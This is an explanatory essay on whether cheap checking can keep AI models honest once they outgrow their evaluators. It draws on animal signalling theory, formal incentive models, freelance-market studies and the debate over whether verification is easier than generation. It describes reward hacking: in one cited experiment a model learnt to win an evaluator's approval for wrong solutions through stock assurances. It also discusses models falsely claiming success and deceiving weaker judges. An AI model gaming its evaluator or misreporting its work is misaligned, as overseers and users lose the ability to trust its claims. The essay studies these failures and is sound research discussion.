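# Does cheap checking keep AI systems honest as they outgrow their evaluators?

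## What is the worry about honesty, and what is the objection to it?

Developers train a large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, in two stages. Pre-training fits the model to a very large body of text. Post-training then scores the model's outputs and adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The scores come from an evaluator, which may be a person, a set of software tests or another model. A score can reflect only the differences that the evaluator can detect, so a false answer that looks as good as a true one earns the same score.

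The erosion forecast is the prediction that this limit will become more serious as models improve. On this view, a widening gap in ability between models and their evaluators removes the conditions under which training rewards honest outputs. The objection is that many claims stay easy to check however hard they are to produce. Both positions draw on signalling theory, a branch of biology that studies why animals with conflicting interests do not constantly mislead one another.

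### Functional deception

Early students of animal behaviour largely thought that communication benefits both sides, with the sender broadcasting its internal state and the receiver responding suitably. Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued against this view in a 1978 paper, "Animal signals: Information or manipulation?". Natural selection favours behaviour that helps the animal performing it, so they proposed treating a signal as an attempt to make the receiver do something that benefits the sender. According to Hurd's summary in *Honest Signaling* (2010), they argued that manipulation by senders and "sales resistance" by receivers evolve together in an arms race.

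Searcy and Nowicki (2005), in *The Evolution of Animal Communication*, point out that the manipulation view doesn't explain why receivers respond to signals at all. If signals carried no useful information on average, receivers would evolve to ignore them, senders would gain nothing by signalling, and signalling would disappear. Yet animals still signal. The usual answer is that signals can be honest on average, meaning that they are sometimes false but true often enough that a receiver does better by heeding them than by ignoring them. Hurd compares this to a city where 5% of the $20 bills are counterfeit, and people still accept the bills but treat each one as worth $19.

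Searcy and Nowicki define deception by three conditions: a receiver registers a signal Y from a sender, the receiver responds in a way that benefits the sender and would be appropriate if Y meant X, and X is not the case. For example, a bird's alarm call usually occurs when a predator is present, and it sends the flock into cover. If there is no predator and the caller gains when the others flee, the call is deceptive. Hurd mentions field studies of birds in which about half the alarm calls came with no predator present and gave the caller a chance at food that the rest of the flock had uncovered. The condition that the sender benefits separates deception from error, because without it a bird that mistook a falling leaf for a hawk would count as a deceiver.

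This definition doesn't depend on what the caller believes or wants. A false alarm ought to have the same benefits and harms for the caller and the flock whether or not the caller can form an intention, so mental states are largely irrelevant to a biologist studying what selection favours. Biologists call deception defined this way "functional deception" and reserve "intentional deception" for cases in which the sender means to create a false belief.

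*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) applied the definition to an AI sender and a human receiver, and suggested reading "benefit" as a lower loss or a higher reward, the quantities that training optimises. Its one change was to count withholding a signal as deceptive too, because people want AI systems to cooperate with them, whereas no one expects rival animals to cooperate. In the same tradition, a later survey, *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025), calls a signal deceptive if it leads the receiver to a belief that conflicts with the sender's own, and to an action that is reasonable given that belief and actually or potentially benefits the sender. The receiver can be a person, an automated evaluation system or another AI.

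Leaving intent out of the definition of deception has a practical advantage. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) notes that researchers have not settled whether, or how far, it is useful to attribute intentions to language models. If the definition required intent, they would have to settle this before they could find that any model had deceived. Effects are easier to measure. Chen and colleagues list observable marks of a deceptive pattern: the signal becomes more likely as its benefit to the model rises, it recurs in similar contexts, and controlled interventions show that it changes what the receiver believes and does. A model that invents a citation because it has no access to the real one has made an error, but if it keeps inventing citations because readers reward them, the same behaviour is functional deception.

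Their last condition fits this aim poorly, since it compares the receiver's belief with the sender's and so brings back one mental state after they dismissed another. The biological definition requires checking only whether X is the case, so it is easier to apply to a model whose beliefs no one can reliably read.

The functional sense is broad. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adapts a scale of deception in animals. The scale runs from a stick insect, whose camouflage comes from its body, through a dog that has learned a trick by conditioning, to a poker player who bluffs because of a belief about how the opponent will read the bluff. The paper focuses on deception like the poker player's. The erosion forecast requires only a habit like the dog's, which the model has because training rewarded it.

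### From animals to training

In the signalling picture of training, the model is the sender, its outputs are the signals, and the evaluator is the receiver. Reward acts like natural selection, making the kinds of output that score well more common. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) builds a formal model along these lines, with AI systems as speakers and a human evaluator as judge. The judge wants to pick the response of the better-informed system, while each system is rewarded for being picked. Those aims coincide only as far as the judge can tell which system is better informed.

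Different kinds of evaluator fail in different ways. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that language models acting as judges respond to an answer's position and length and favour their own output, that rewards derived from a model's own judgements can reinforce its mistakes, and that a model can exploit whatever a set of tests leaves out. The survey adds that accepting wrong answers, the kind of mistake the forecast concerns, generally does more damage in training than rejecting right ones.

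One weakness of the analogy is that developers write the reward, while nobody designs natural selection. *Alignment of Language Agents* sees this as an advantage. Biologists must infer what benefits an animal from its fitness, which is hard to measure, whereas developers control and can measure a model's training objective, so they can try to avoid rewarding deception. But they can only reward or penalize what they can observe. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, illustrate this with an AI that answers questions about the weather. Its developers have readings for temperature, rainfall and wind but none for sunshine. They can therefore mark an answer about temperature right or wrong, but not an answer about sunshine, even if the model has worked it out correctly from the other readings.

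Training also changes a single model, whereas selection sorts a population. When developers adjust the model based on one kind of claim, they may also change how it handles claims that nobody scored. So honesty or dishonesty that is rewarded in some outputs could spread to others.

The receivers differ too. A flock that hears too many false alarms stops fleeing, which limits what a cheat can gain. An evaluator in training can't stop responding, because it has to score every output, and its standards rise only when the developers raise them. It is also usually the user, not the evaluator, who later acts on the model's claims. Training therefore lacks the limit that keeps animal signals honest on average, unless developers supply one.

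### The erosion forecast

Stated as an argument, the forecast has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Training rewards honest claims over false ones only if the evaluator tends to catch the false ones.
2. Catching a false claim takes ability, and takes more of it as the claims get harder.
3. Models outgrow their evaluators, so the capability gap widens.
4. Evaluators therefore catch a shrinking share of false claims, and training comes to reward claims that merely look right.

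A true answer to a hard question usually takes more work to find than a plausible one. If both get the same score, training does not favour the true answer, and if the plausible one scores higher because it reads better, training favours it instead. The worry therefore applies even to models with no preference for falsehood.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) presents some evidence for the second premise. The researchers tested how well language models of different sizes could judge whether other models were honest or deceptive. The judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Because those models were already deceptive, the test shows that a weak judge can fail to catch false claims, but it doesn't show whether training under such a judge would lead models to make them.

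An experiment in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) bears on that further step. Its method uses no answer key and instead rewards a model based on an evaluator's answers to questions about the model's solutions. Accuracy on reasoning problems rose at first. When training continued far past that point, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising, because the model had learnt to get a "Yes" from the evaluator for wrong solutions. Its reasoning filled up with repetitions of the final answer and stock assurances that this answer was the only logical one. This closely fits the functional definition, since the evaluator accepts something false and the model is rewarded for it. It does not quite fit the forecast, because the model was evaluating its own work, so no stronger system was deceiving a weaker one. The evaluator's tendency to agree was enough for the model to exploit.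 The capability gap may make such failures more common without being necessary for them.

Friedl and colleagues give a stronger, formal version of the worry. They define honesty as the accurate reporting of an agent's own beliefs, and prove that no training strategy that relies on feedback about behaviour alone can produce an honest agent with certainty, even if all the feedback is correct. Such feedback cannot distinguish an agent that reports what it believes from one that reports what the evaluator would mark as true. The two answer differently only on questions the evaluator would get wrong, and if all the feedback is correct, training never includes those questions, so both agents earn the same rewards. The proof does not show how likely training is to produce the second agent.

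### The objection

Critics accept that honesty depends on catching false claims, and they can accept that models will outgrow their evaluators. But they reject the second premise, that evaluators must be able to produce a true claim to catch a false one.

A solved sudoku is the simplest case. Each of the grid's nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes must contain the digits 1 to 9 once. Someone who could never have solved the puzzle can check all 27 groups and confirm that the printed clues are unchanged in a few minutes. Checking takes no longer when the puzzle is harder to solve. A patient evaluator will therefore catch a false claim to have solved the puzzle, however much more capable the model is.

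Now suppose that a model asserts that a country's economy will be a third larger in ten years. The evaluator can look up the sources and redo the arithmetic, but that won't establish whether the figure is right. To judge it today, the evaluator would need to understand the economy about as well as the model does, and a more capable model can write a more persuasive case for a wrong number. The figure will be trivial to check in ten years, but the developers have to score the answer now. The second premise holds in this case. The question of how many claims resemble the sudoku is part of a wider dispute over whether checking an answer is easier than producing one.

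Nor does a useful check have to establish the truth directly. Besides testing judges, Qiu and colleagues tried a method called peer prediction, which scores a model's answer by how much it helps a third model, the "expert", to predict what another model answered. If A is the answer under assessment and B the other model's answer, the score is

log Pr(B | A) − log Pr(B),

with both probabilities supplied by the expert. The expert never has to decide which answer is correct. In one experiment the researchers took a model of 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) that earlier fine-tuning had made less truthful. Training on peer-prediction scores recovered most of the loss, although the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters, about a sixtieth as many. Resistance to deception grew as the gap in size widened, the reverse of what happened with the judges. The theory behind the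 method has its conditions. Honesty is the best policy for each model provided that the others are honest too, and the models must either hold the same prior expectations or form a large and varied pool. Models that learnt the same mistake from similar data could presumably predict one another very well.

In the experiment where the model learnt to get a "Yes" for wrong solutions, giving the evaluator the true answer on 1% of the prompts was enough to prevent the collapse in accuracy. The theory of cheap honest signals addresses why so few direct checks can be enough.

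The objection has a strong form and a weak form. The strong form is that the erosion forecast is wrong, because weaker evaluators will still be able to check enough important claims with little effort for training to keep rewarding honesty, however far AI systems outgrow them. This requires either that nearly all important claims are as easy to check as the sudoku, or that a model that learns honesty on claims people can check stays honest on the rest. The theorem of Friedl and colleagues means that feedback on behaviour cannot guarantee the second, though it might still happen in practice.

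The moderate form of the objection is that the forecast is true in some domains and false in others. This needs far less support, since one family of checks that still works across a wide capability gap is enough to establish it. It is also a far larger concession, because someone who holds only the moderate form does not dispute that training will come to reward persuasive but false ten-year predictions. They still have to find out how much of what people ask of AI systems is of that kind.

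## Why would a cheap check keep an AI's claims honest?

Both forms of the objection assume that an easy check can make honesty worthwhile for a sender whose interests differ from the receiver's. For a long time, the leading theory of animal signals suggested otherwise. The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in the 1970s that signals are reliable because producing them takes resources that only an animal in good condition can spare. If this idea, known as the handicap principle, held for all signals, it would undermine the objection, because a language model can write a false sentence as easily as a true one.

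### Honest signals without the expense

Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, showed that honest signals don't have to be expensive. In their model, each signaller has a quality q, which it knows and the receiver does not. It sends a signal s, which amounts to a claim to have quality s. Signallers do better when receivers think more highly of them, while receivers do better by judging accurately, so their interests conflict. In the simplest version, the cost C of sending a signal is

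C(q, s) = 0 if s ≤ q, and C(q, s) = ∞ if s > q.

A signaller can claim any quality up to its true one without penalty, but claiming more is fatal. It has no reason to claim less than its true quality, because higher claims bring better treatment. Every signaller therefore reports its quality exactly, and none of them incurs a penalty.

A milder penalty also works. Suppose each extra unit of claimed quality brings a benefit of 1, and each unit of exaggeration carries a penalty of 2. Exaggerating by one unit then leaves the signaller worse off by 1, while honest signallers incur no penalty. Lachmann and colleagues proved a similar result for costs that rise smoothly. For the honest claim to be the best one, the cost must rise as fast as the benefit at that claim. This fixes the slope of the cost curve there but barely constrains its height, because the cost can stay close to zero until just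 short of the true quality and then climb steeply. Honesty therefore depends on the cost a signaller would incur by deviating, and the cost honest signallers actually incur can be arbitrarily small.

Some signals can't have a cost curve of this shape. A chick's begging calls may attract predators, and that risk may be the same whether the chick is starving or nearly full. If the cost doesn't depend on the signaller's condition, the theory does predict that honest signals will be costly.

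### The peacock and the sparrow

A signal's burden on its sender can depend on whether the signal is true only if something connects the two. Lachmann and colleagues compared two idealised cases. In the first, a peacock's tail advertises his genetic quality, which shows only in how well his offspring survive and breed. The peahen has to choose a mate long before then, so she can neither verify the advertisement nor punish a false one. The tail itself therefore has to be a burden, and one that a weaker male would find harder to bear.

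A male sparrow's black throat patch, or bib, signals his fighting ability. The bib takes few resources to grow, so a weak bird could easily wear a large one. But a rival that doubts the signal can test it by coming closer or, at worst, starting a fight, and sparrows attack birds whose bibs exaggerate their strength. The two signals differ because the sparrow's rivals can check the message, whatever it is about.

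From this comparison Lachmann and colleagues predicted that cheap signals will suffice when sender and receiver want the same thing, or when their interests conflict but the receiver can verify the claim. Otherwise signals will have to be costly. They expected people to need costly signals in three cases:

- the two sides deal with each other only once
- the claim concerns something that nobody can otherwise verify
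- the expected gain from deceiving exceeds the expected punishment.

Their argument also explains why production costs can't keep language honest. They imagined a man asking a relative for food in a language of six words: "goat", "rabbit", "apple", "one", "two" and "three". The word "two" would have to be costly enough to stop him from asking for two goats when he needs one, which would make it too costly to use when he asks for two apples. The penalty has to attach to the whole request, and the listener who interprets it is best placed to impose it. Similarly, a model can write "all the tests pass" just as easily when it is false as when it is true, so only someone who compares the report with the test results can penalize a false one.

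Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, gave a general method for finding every cost curve that keeps a signal honest. Let x be how far a signaller's request departs from what the receiver would willingly give if it knew the signaller's quality, so that x = 0 is honest. Near that point, in the simpler case where costs and benefits add up, the benefit to the signaller is roughly

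B₀ + B₁x + B₂x²,

and the cost curves that support honesty have the form

C₀ + B₁x + (B₂ + ε)x², with ε greater than 0.

Subtracting the cost from the benefit leaves B₀ − C₀ − εx², which is largest at x = 0 whatever C₀ is. C₀ is an honest signaller's cost, and it can be large, zero or negative. If it is negative, the signal benefits its sender however the receiver responds. Számadó and colleagues therefore prefer the term "trade-offs" for what a signaller would gain and lose by signalling differently. They found that the honest cost can also be zero or negative when costs and benefits are multiplied together, although the terms are then no longer independent. They also doubt the standard account of the peacock, citing studies in which the train did not hinder movement and males with longer trains took off faster.

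They also warn that proving an honest equilibrium exists does not show that a population will reach it, because signallers and receivers may settle into a partly dishonest one instead. Likewise, training may not find the honest policy even if the scoring rule gives honesty the best score. For example, if a model almost never admits failure, training has few admissions to reward.

To test the theory, researchers have to measure what happens to an animal that signals falsely. Bachmann, Cortesi and colleagues (2017) did this in *Real‐time social selection maintains honesty of a dynamic visual signal* with the Princess of Burundi, a cichlid fish with a black stripe across its face. The fish can easily darken or pale the stripe within seconds by moving pigment inside its skin cells. When the researchers staged fights between 20 matched pairs, the winners ended with dark stripes and the losers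 with pale ones. They then artificially darkened the stripes of some fish, paled those of others, gave a control group a sham treatment, and placed each fish in front of a mirror. Fish with darkened stripes directed 2.6 times as much aggression at their reflections as controls did, and fish with paled stripes 1.5 times as much. The fish therefore punished false signals of both strength and weakness, but punished those of weakness less severely.

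Each fish was reacting to its own altered reflection, so the experiment could not show how a dispute between two animals would end, or whether punishment makes a cheat signal honestly afterwards. The artificial stripes were also darker or paler than any of the control stripes, so some of the aggression may have been a reaction to an unusual face. Still, the experiment measured the quantity that matters in the theory, which is the extra penalty for a false signal compared with a true one.

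### A condition for AI claims

The same reasoning gives a simple condition for when training rewards an AI model for honesty. Consider a model that has tried a task and failed. It can either report the failure or claim to have succeeded. Its score depends on five quantities:

- G is the score for a claim of success that the evaluator accepts.
- H is the score for honestly reporting failure.
- L is the penalty for a false claim that the evaluator catches, so the model scores −L.
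- a is the audit rate, the share of claims that the evaluator checks.
- d is the detection rate, the probability that a check exposes a false claim.

The evaluator catches a false claim with probability a·d. The expected score for making one is therefore

(1 − a·d)·G − a·d·L = G − a·d·(G + L).

Honesty pays when H is at least this large, which rearranges to

a·d ≥ (G − H)/(G + L).

The model doesn't need to calculate any of this, because training on average favours whichever report scores higher.

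Suppose, for example, that G = 1, H = 0.2 and L = 1. The threshold is then 0.8/2 = 0.4, so honesty is at least as good as bluffing if the evaluator catches at least 40% of false claims. If a false claim carries no penalty (L = 0), the threshold doubles to 0.8. If an honest report of failure also earns nothing (H = 0), the threshold is 1, and the evaluator would have to catch every false claim just to make honesty as good as bluffing.

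Lachmann and colleagues expected people to need costly signals in three cases, which match different parts of the condition. When two people deal only once, the victim has little chance to punish a lie later, so L is close to zero. When nobody can verify a claim, d is close to zero. When the temptation to lie is large, G is large compared with L, and the threshold approaches 1. A peahen that can't verify a male's quality can rely on a costly signal instead, but an evaluator can't do the same if a model can produce false text as easily as true text, unless the developers can demand supporting evidence that is harder to produce for a false claim.

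The developers choose G, H, L and, within their budget, a. A wider capability gap affects the condition only through the detection rate, d. To isolate the gap's effect, suppose the evaluator checks every claim, so a = 1. In one domain, d falls from 0.8 to 0.3 as models improve, while in another it stays at 0.95 however capable the models become. The table gives the expected scores, with G = 1 and H = 0.2 as before.

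| Detection rate | Honest report of failure | False claim with L = 1 | False claim with L = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.2 | −0.9 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

With a penalty of 1, the threshold detection rate is 0.4. In the first domain, the detection rate falls from 0.8 to 0.3, so false claims go from scoring worse than honest reports to scoring better. In the second domain, honest reports continue to score better. The erosion forecast therefore predicts that most domains will behave like the first, while the moderate form of the objection requires only that some behave like the second.

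The condition also suggests two ways for developers to respond when detection gets worse. They can give more credit for admitting failure. At a detection rate of 0.3, raising H from 0.2 to 0.4 makes honesty the higher-scoring choice again, but the model then gains less by solving the task instead of admitting failure. Or they can raise the penalty. With H still at 0.2, a penalty of about 1.7 restores honesty at the same detection rate, and a penalty of 15 would be enough even at a detection rate of 0.05.

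Large penalties also make rare checks effective. If a check always exposes a false claim but the evaluator checks only 1% of claims, honesty is the better strategy once L reaches 79. This only partly explains why, in the experiment, giving an evaluator the true answer on 1% of prompts stopped a model from learning to fool it. The evaluator also scored the other 99% of solutions, and it presumably rejected some wrong ones without help, since accuracy had at first risen under its scores alone. The reliable checks may have needed to supply only part of the incentive to give correct solutions.

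### When a check punishes honest claims

Even if large penalties can make up for poor detection, developers can't keep models honest in every domain just by raising the penalties, because checks also reject some true claims.

Lachmann and colleagues found the same problem among the sparrows. Honest signalling does a bird no harm if rivals read every bib correctly, but rivals that sometimes misread bibs will attack some honest birds. The harsher the penalty for exaggerating, the more harmful these mistaken attacks are. Selection should therefore favour signals that are harder to misread.

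For AI claims, let f be the probability that a check wrongly rejects a true claim of success. The expected score for a true claim is then

G − a·f·(G + L).

If every claim is checked and the original numbers hold, an f of 0.1 reduces the score for a true claim from 1 to 0.8. At an f of 0.4, the score falls to 0.2, the same as for reporting failure. Above that, a model that had solved the task would score better by reporting failure. So f must stay below the same threshold that d must reach.

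Suppose d is 0.05 and the developers raise the penalty to 15. If f is also 0.05, a true claim, a false claim and an admission of failure all have an expected score of 0.2, so the penalty has removed the reward for being right along with the reward for bluffing.

More generally, suppose that the developers set the audit rate and the penalty just high enough to make honesty pay. At that point a·d·(G + L) equals G − H, so a true claim loses, on average,

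(f/d)·(G − H).

The audit rate and the penalty cancel out, so the loss to honest claims depends on how often the check rejects true claims (f) compared with false ones (d). If f is 0.05, the loss is about 0.04 when d is 0.95, about 0.13 when d is 0.3, and the full 0.8 when d is 0.05. A growing capability gap can therefore increase the loss to honest claims even if developers keep raising penalties so that false claims gain nothing.

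An evaluator can also encourage bluffing by punishing honest admissions of failure. Suppose it mistakes half of these admissions for attempts to avoid work and scores them −1, the same as a false claim. The average score for admitting failure falls from 0.2 to −0.4, and the detection rate needed to make honesty the better policy rises from 0.4 to 0.7. At a detection rate of 0.6, which was enough before, bluffing would now be the better policy.

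Precise claims reduce these errors. An evaluator is less likely to misjudge "The function returns the right answer on these 50 inputs" than "the code works well". A model whose claims can be checked exactly is like a sparrow whose rivals never misread its bib.

### What happened when AI made cover letters cheap

Lachmann and colleagues also expected signals to be less stable when their honesty depends on being hard to produce. Senders gain from finding easier ways to produce the same signal, and a series of such innovations could make it worthless. When receivers punish false signals instead, senders can't reduce the penalty themselves.

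Generative AI provided a natural experiment on this point in the market for freelance work. On Freelancer.com, workers apply for short jobs by naming a price and writing a short cover letter. Tailoring a letter to a particular job used to take some effort, so a tailored letter could show that the worker was able or interested. On 19 April 2023 the platform introduced a tool that wrote such a letter at the click of a button. Only workers on certain membership plans could use the tool, and employers could not see who had used it.

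Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, analysed about 5.8 million applications to 114,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing, from three months before the tool's launch to five months after it. They scored each letter by how closely its keywords matched the job description. Before the launch, a letter that scored one standard deviation higher had a 17% better chance of winning the job. They estimated the tool's effect by comparing how scores changed among workers with and without access. Access raised scores by 0.16 standard deviations on average, and using the tool raised them by an estimated 1.31. Workers who had previously written more generic letters gained the most, so the letters became less useful for telling workers apart.

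Employers soon paid less attention to the letters. After the launch, the correlation between how well a worker had tailored a letter and whether the employer contacted the worker fell by 52%, and the correlation with job offers disappeared. The correlation between being contacted and a worker's reputation score, which summarises past work and reviews on the platform, rose by 22%. Employers seem to have relied more on work histories, which a better letter can't change. This shift towards work histories appeared when employers decided whom to contact, but not when they made offers.

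The link between tailoring and callbacks also weakened among letters written without the platform's tool, by 36%, compared with 70% among letters written with it. Employers could not reliably tell the two apart, so workers who still wrote their letters without AI got less credit for doing so. However, some workers who didn't use the platform's tool may have used other AI tools, which the researchers could not observe.

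The 52% fall is weaker evidence of the tool's effect than the change in the letters themselves, because it comes from comparing the whole market before and after the launch, with no unaffected market as a control. OpenAI had released GPT-4, which could also write cover letters, only a month earlier, so the fall may reflect the spread of AI writing in general as well as this tool. The timing and the larger fall among AI-assisted letters fit the explanation that employers stopped trusting a signal that had become easy to produce, but they don't show how much of the fall was due to this tool and how much to AI writing in general.

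Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on the same platform from January 2021 to July 2024. They used a language model to grade how closely each application addressed the job. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employers valued a one-standard-deviation increase in this grade about as much as a $26 lower bid, in a market where most bids were between $30 and $250. In the last months of the data, they valued it about as much as a $15 lower bid.

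They also tested whether the letters had been informative. Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on an application wrote better-tailored ones, and better-tailored applications predicted that the worker, if hired, would finish the job with a five-star rating. After ChatGPT, tailoring no longer predicted this. Among applications written with the platform's tool, those that took longer received lower grades for tailoring. The later test covers only 1,659 hired workers, against 8,185 in the earlier one, and neither includes rejected applicants. But the estimated link between tailoring and the outcome fell almost to zero, so the smaller sample probably doesn't fully explain the change.

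Both studies support the prediction that a signal loses its value when AI removes the effort behind it. They offer less direct evidence that checks keep claims honest. A tailored letter is not a false statement, and employers ignored the letters rather than punishing anyone. Neither study concerns an AI system made honest or dishonest by training. The work histories are the closest thing to a check in these studies, because they come from jobs that earlier employers had paid for and rated.

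Even a signal that survives may carry less information than the one it replaces. Galdin and Silbert estimated that what employers could see about a worker, including reputation, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability between workers. They then simulated a market in which applications revealed nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often than before, and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or in the share of jobs filled or completed during the months after the launch. But those measures could stay the same while different people got the jobs. The platform's detailed reviews also gave employers another way to judge workers, which they would not have when hiring someone for a first job.

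## Is checking a claim easier than producing it?

A wider capability gap weakens the incentive to be honest only if it lowers the rate at which evaluators detect dishonesty. Supporters of the objection expect this rate to stay high in many domains because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. They base this partly on everyday experience and partly on P versus NP, a famous unsolved question in computer science.

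### P and NP

In computer science, a yes-or-no problem is in the class P if some method always solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size n, such as n² or n³. It is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate, a piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the certificate and solve the problem itself. Nobody has proved whether NP contains problems outside P, but most computer scientists believe it does.

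For example, on a map of towns with roads between some pairs of them, a Hamiltonian cycle is a round trip along the roads that visits every town exactly once. A person can check a proposed cycle through 20 towns in a minute or two, by confirming that each town appears once and that all 20 roads it uses are on the map. Finding a cycle may be much harder, since there are about 60 million billion ways to order a round trip of 20 towns. Known methods avoid trying every order, but on the hardest maps their running time still grows exponentially with the number of towns.

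Factoring a number is also much harder than checking its factors. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking someone else to recover them from the product. Recovering the primes is practically impossible, but a computer can check a proposed pair in a split second.

In both examples, the work of checking depends on the size of the problem, not on the solver's ability. A detection rate based on such checks would hold however far an AI system's ability exceeded its evaluator's. People often infer from examples like these that checking a claim is generally easier than producing it.

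### The program that halts

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), rejected that inference in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so if P and NP differ, it follows only that some problems with easy checks are hard to solve. That doesn't establish how many problems have easy checks.

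He added an example in which checking is harder than producing. Writing a program that halts is easy, such as one that prints a word and stops. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can correctly determine for every program whether it halts.

One commenter objected that this compares an easy case for the producer with the hardest case for the checker. If someone asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and receives one of 6.0000001 inches, measuring it will be difficult, but they can ask for a taller pile. Likewise, someone who receives a baffling program can ask for one that obviously halts. Someone replied that the problem comes from adversaries. A checker has to handle whatever arrives, and an adversary will look for cases that seem clear but aren't, so the checker won't know to ask again. Training can create this problem without any hostile intent, because it reinforces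 whichever false claims get past the evaluator.

Other commenters pointed out that a checker in complexity theory receives a certificate along with the answer, whereas Wentworth's checker gets only the program. Checking whether a very large number is the product of exactly two primes is hard, but it becomes easy if whoever made the number also supplies the primes. Evaluators can likewise require a model to support its claims and reject any claim whose support they can't follow. This makes false claims easier to catch, but evaluators will also reject true claims that have no simple support, which reduces the reward for being right.

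Participants in the thread also debated how much a checker needs to catch. The first commenter had observed that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and that investigators often uncover fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. Someone replied that this is true only because nobody expects reviewers or investigators to catch everything. The commenter answered that delegating work to AI requires only a "meaningful probability of being caught". For training, the commenter has the stronger argument. If the penalty for a caught lie equals the reward for a successful one, catching somewhat more than 40% of false claims can be enough to make honesty more rewarding than lying. But a 40% chance of catching a lie is little protection for a user who acts on a single high-stakes claim.

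In computer security, a defender has to inspect a whole program to find a flaw that an attacker can hide in one place. Once someone points to the flaw, though, others can usually confirm it and can answer a sceptic with a working attack. One commenter noted that confirming flaws one at a time never shows that none remain.

### Smartphones and refrigerators

In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, claimed that evaluation is easier than generation across many domains. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and people can work out which smartphone they prefer without being able to build one. He accepted some exceptions, mostly from cryptography, but held that the principle applies to academic research, including alignment research.

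In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike again told his interviewer, Daniel Filan, that evaluating alignment research, though not easy, is fundamentally easier than doing it, because a reader can recognise a good idea without being able to come up with it. He acknowledged that experts disagree about which alignment research is promising. His plan was to train AI assistants to point out flaws, which people would then confirm. Filan worried that such assistants might learn to write criticisms that merely sound good. Leike called this a valid concern and proposed measuring it by deliberately training a deceptive model and seeing whether the assisted evaluators catch it.

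In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth tries to trace most of his disagreements with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, to a single difference. On his account, Christiano thinks that checking solutions is generally easy, and so expects people to succeed by delegating alignment work to AI. Wentworth thinks that people who delegate often don't know what to look for. He expects that thorough research into any of the goods in his house, such as his keyboard, desk or refrigerator, would usually reveal faults he would gladly have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers don't notice, and he expects alignment work done by AI to have hidden faults for the same reason. This is his best guess at the disagreement, in his own terms rather than Christiano's.

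Leike's smartphone example and Wentworth's refrigerator example are compatible. Leike compares two tasks and finds that choosing a phone is easier than building one. Wentworth asks whether buyers choose well, and believes they miss faults that matter to them. A check can take a thousandth of the effort of production and still miss half the faults. So checking could be easier than production in every case and still miss too many faults to keep models honest.

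However, Wentworth's examples are weak evidence about how often checks fail. A commenter reported the opposite experience, that learning more about popular products mostly revealed clever features he hadn't noticed. Neither gave a count, which would require long research into many products.

For some requests, people can't state what a check would test. A buyer who wants the refrigerator that best serves their own long-term values, for example, can't write those values down. The request is therefore not well defined, unlike counting all the solutions to a logical formula, which may take impossibly long. P and NP classify only exactly stated problems, so the theory doesn't show that requests like the buyer's are easier to check than to fulfill.

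### Verifier's law

Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, divided tasks into three groups.

| Checking compared with producing | Examples |
|---|---|
| Much easier | Solving a sudoku; building a website like Instagram; answering a question that requires a search through hundreds of web pages |
| About as hard | Adding two 900-digit numbers; writing some data-processing programs |
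| Harder | Writing an essay full of factual statements; proposing a diet that would benefit most people |

A check can be reliable even if it is no easier than the task. For example, an evaluator can catch every wrong sum by repeating the addition, which a computer can do almost instantly. Tasks that are harder to check than to do are a more serious problem for honesty. A model can write false statements faster than anyone can look them up, and finding out whether a diet of bison and broccoli is good for people would take years.

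Wei pointed out that preparation can make a task easier to check. For example, a marker with an answer key can grade a competition maths problem at a glance. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, measured how much a key helps. They asked language models to grade another model's answers to hard maths problems and compared the grades with the true results, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A grader with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 when it had the correct answers, while one with 671 billion scored only 0.72 without them. The key more than made up for the smaller grader's lack of ability, although the researchers didn't test it against models trained to fool it. A key also requires someone to know the answer already, which becomes less likely as models solve problems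 that people can't.

Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He listed five properties that make a task verifiable:

- Everyone agrees on what counts as a good solution.
- Checking a solution takes no more than a few seconds.
- Evaluators can check many solutions at once.
- The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
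- The check can rank solutions by quality, instead of only passing or failing them.

Together these properties give a model many informative corrections in a short time. Wei pointed to AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best. It has worked on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of a given size. He also observed that AI has solved most benchmarks researchers have proposed. But as he noted, researchers tend to adopt benchmarks that are easy to score, so these successes don't show how AI performs on tasks that are hard to check.

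Only the fourth property bears directly on honesty. If a check is fast and works on many solutions at once but often passes false claims, training will quickly teach a model to make the false claims that pass.

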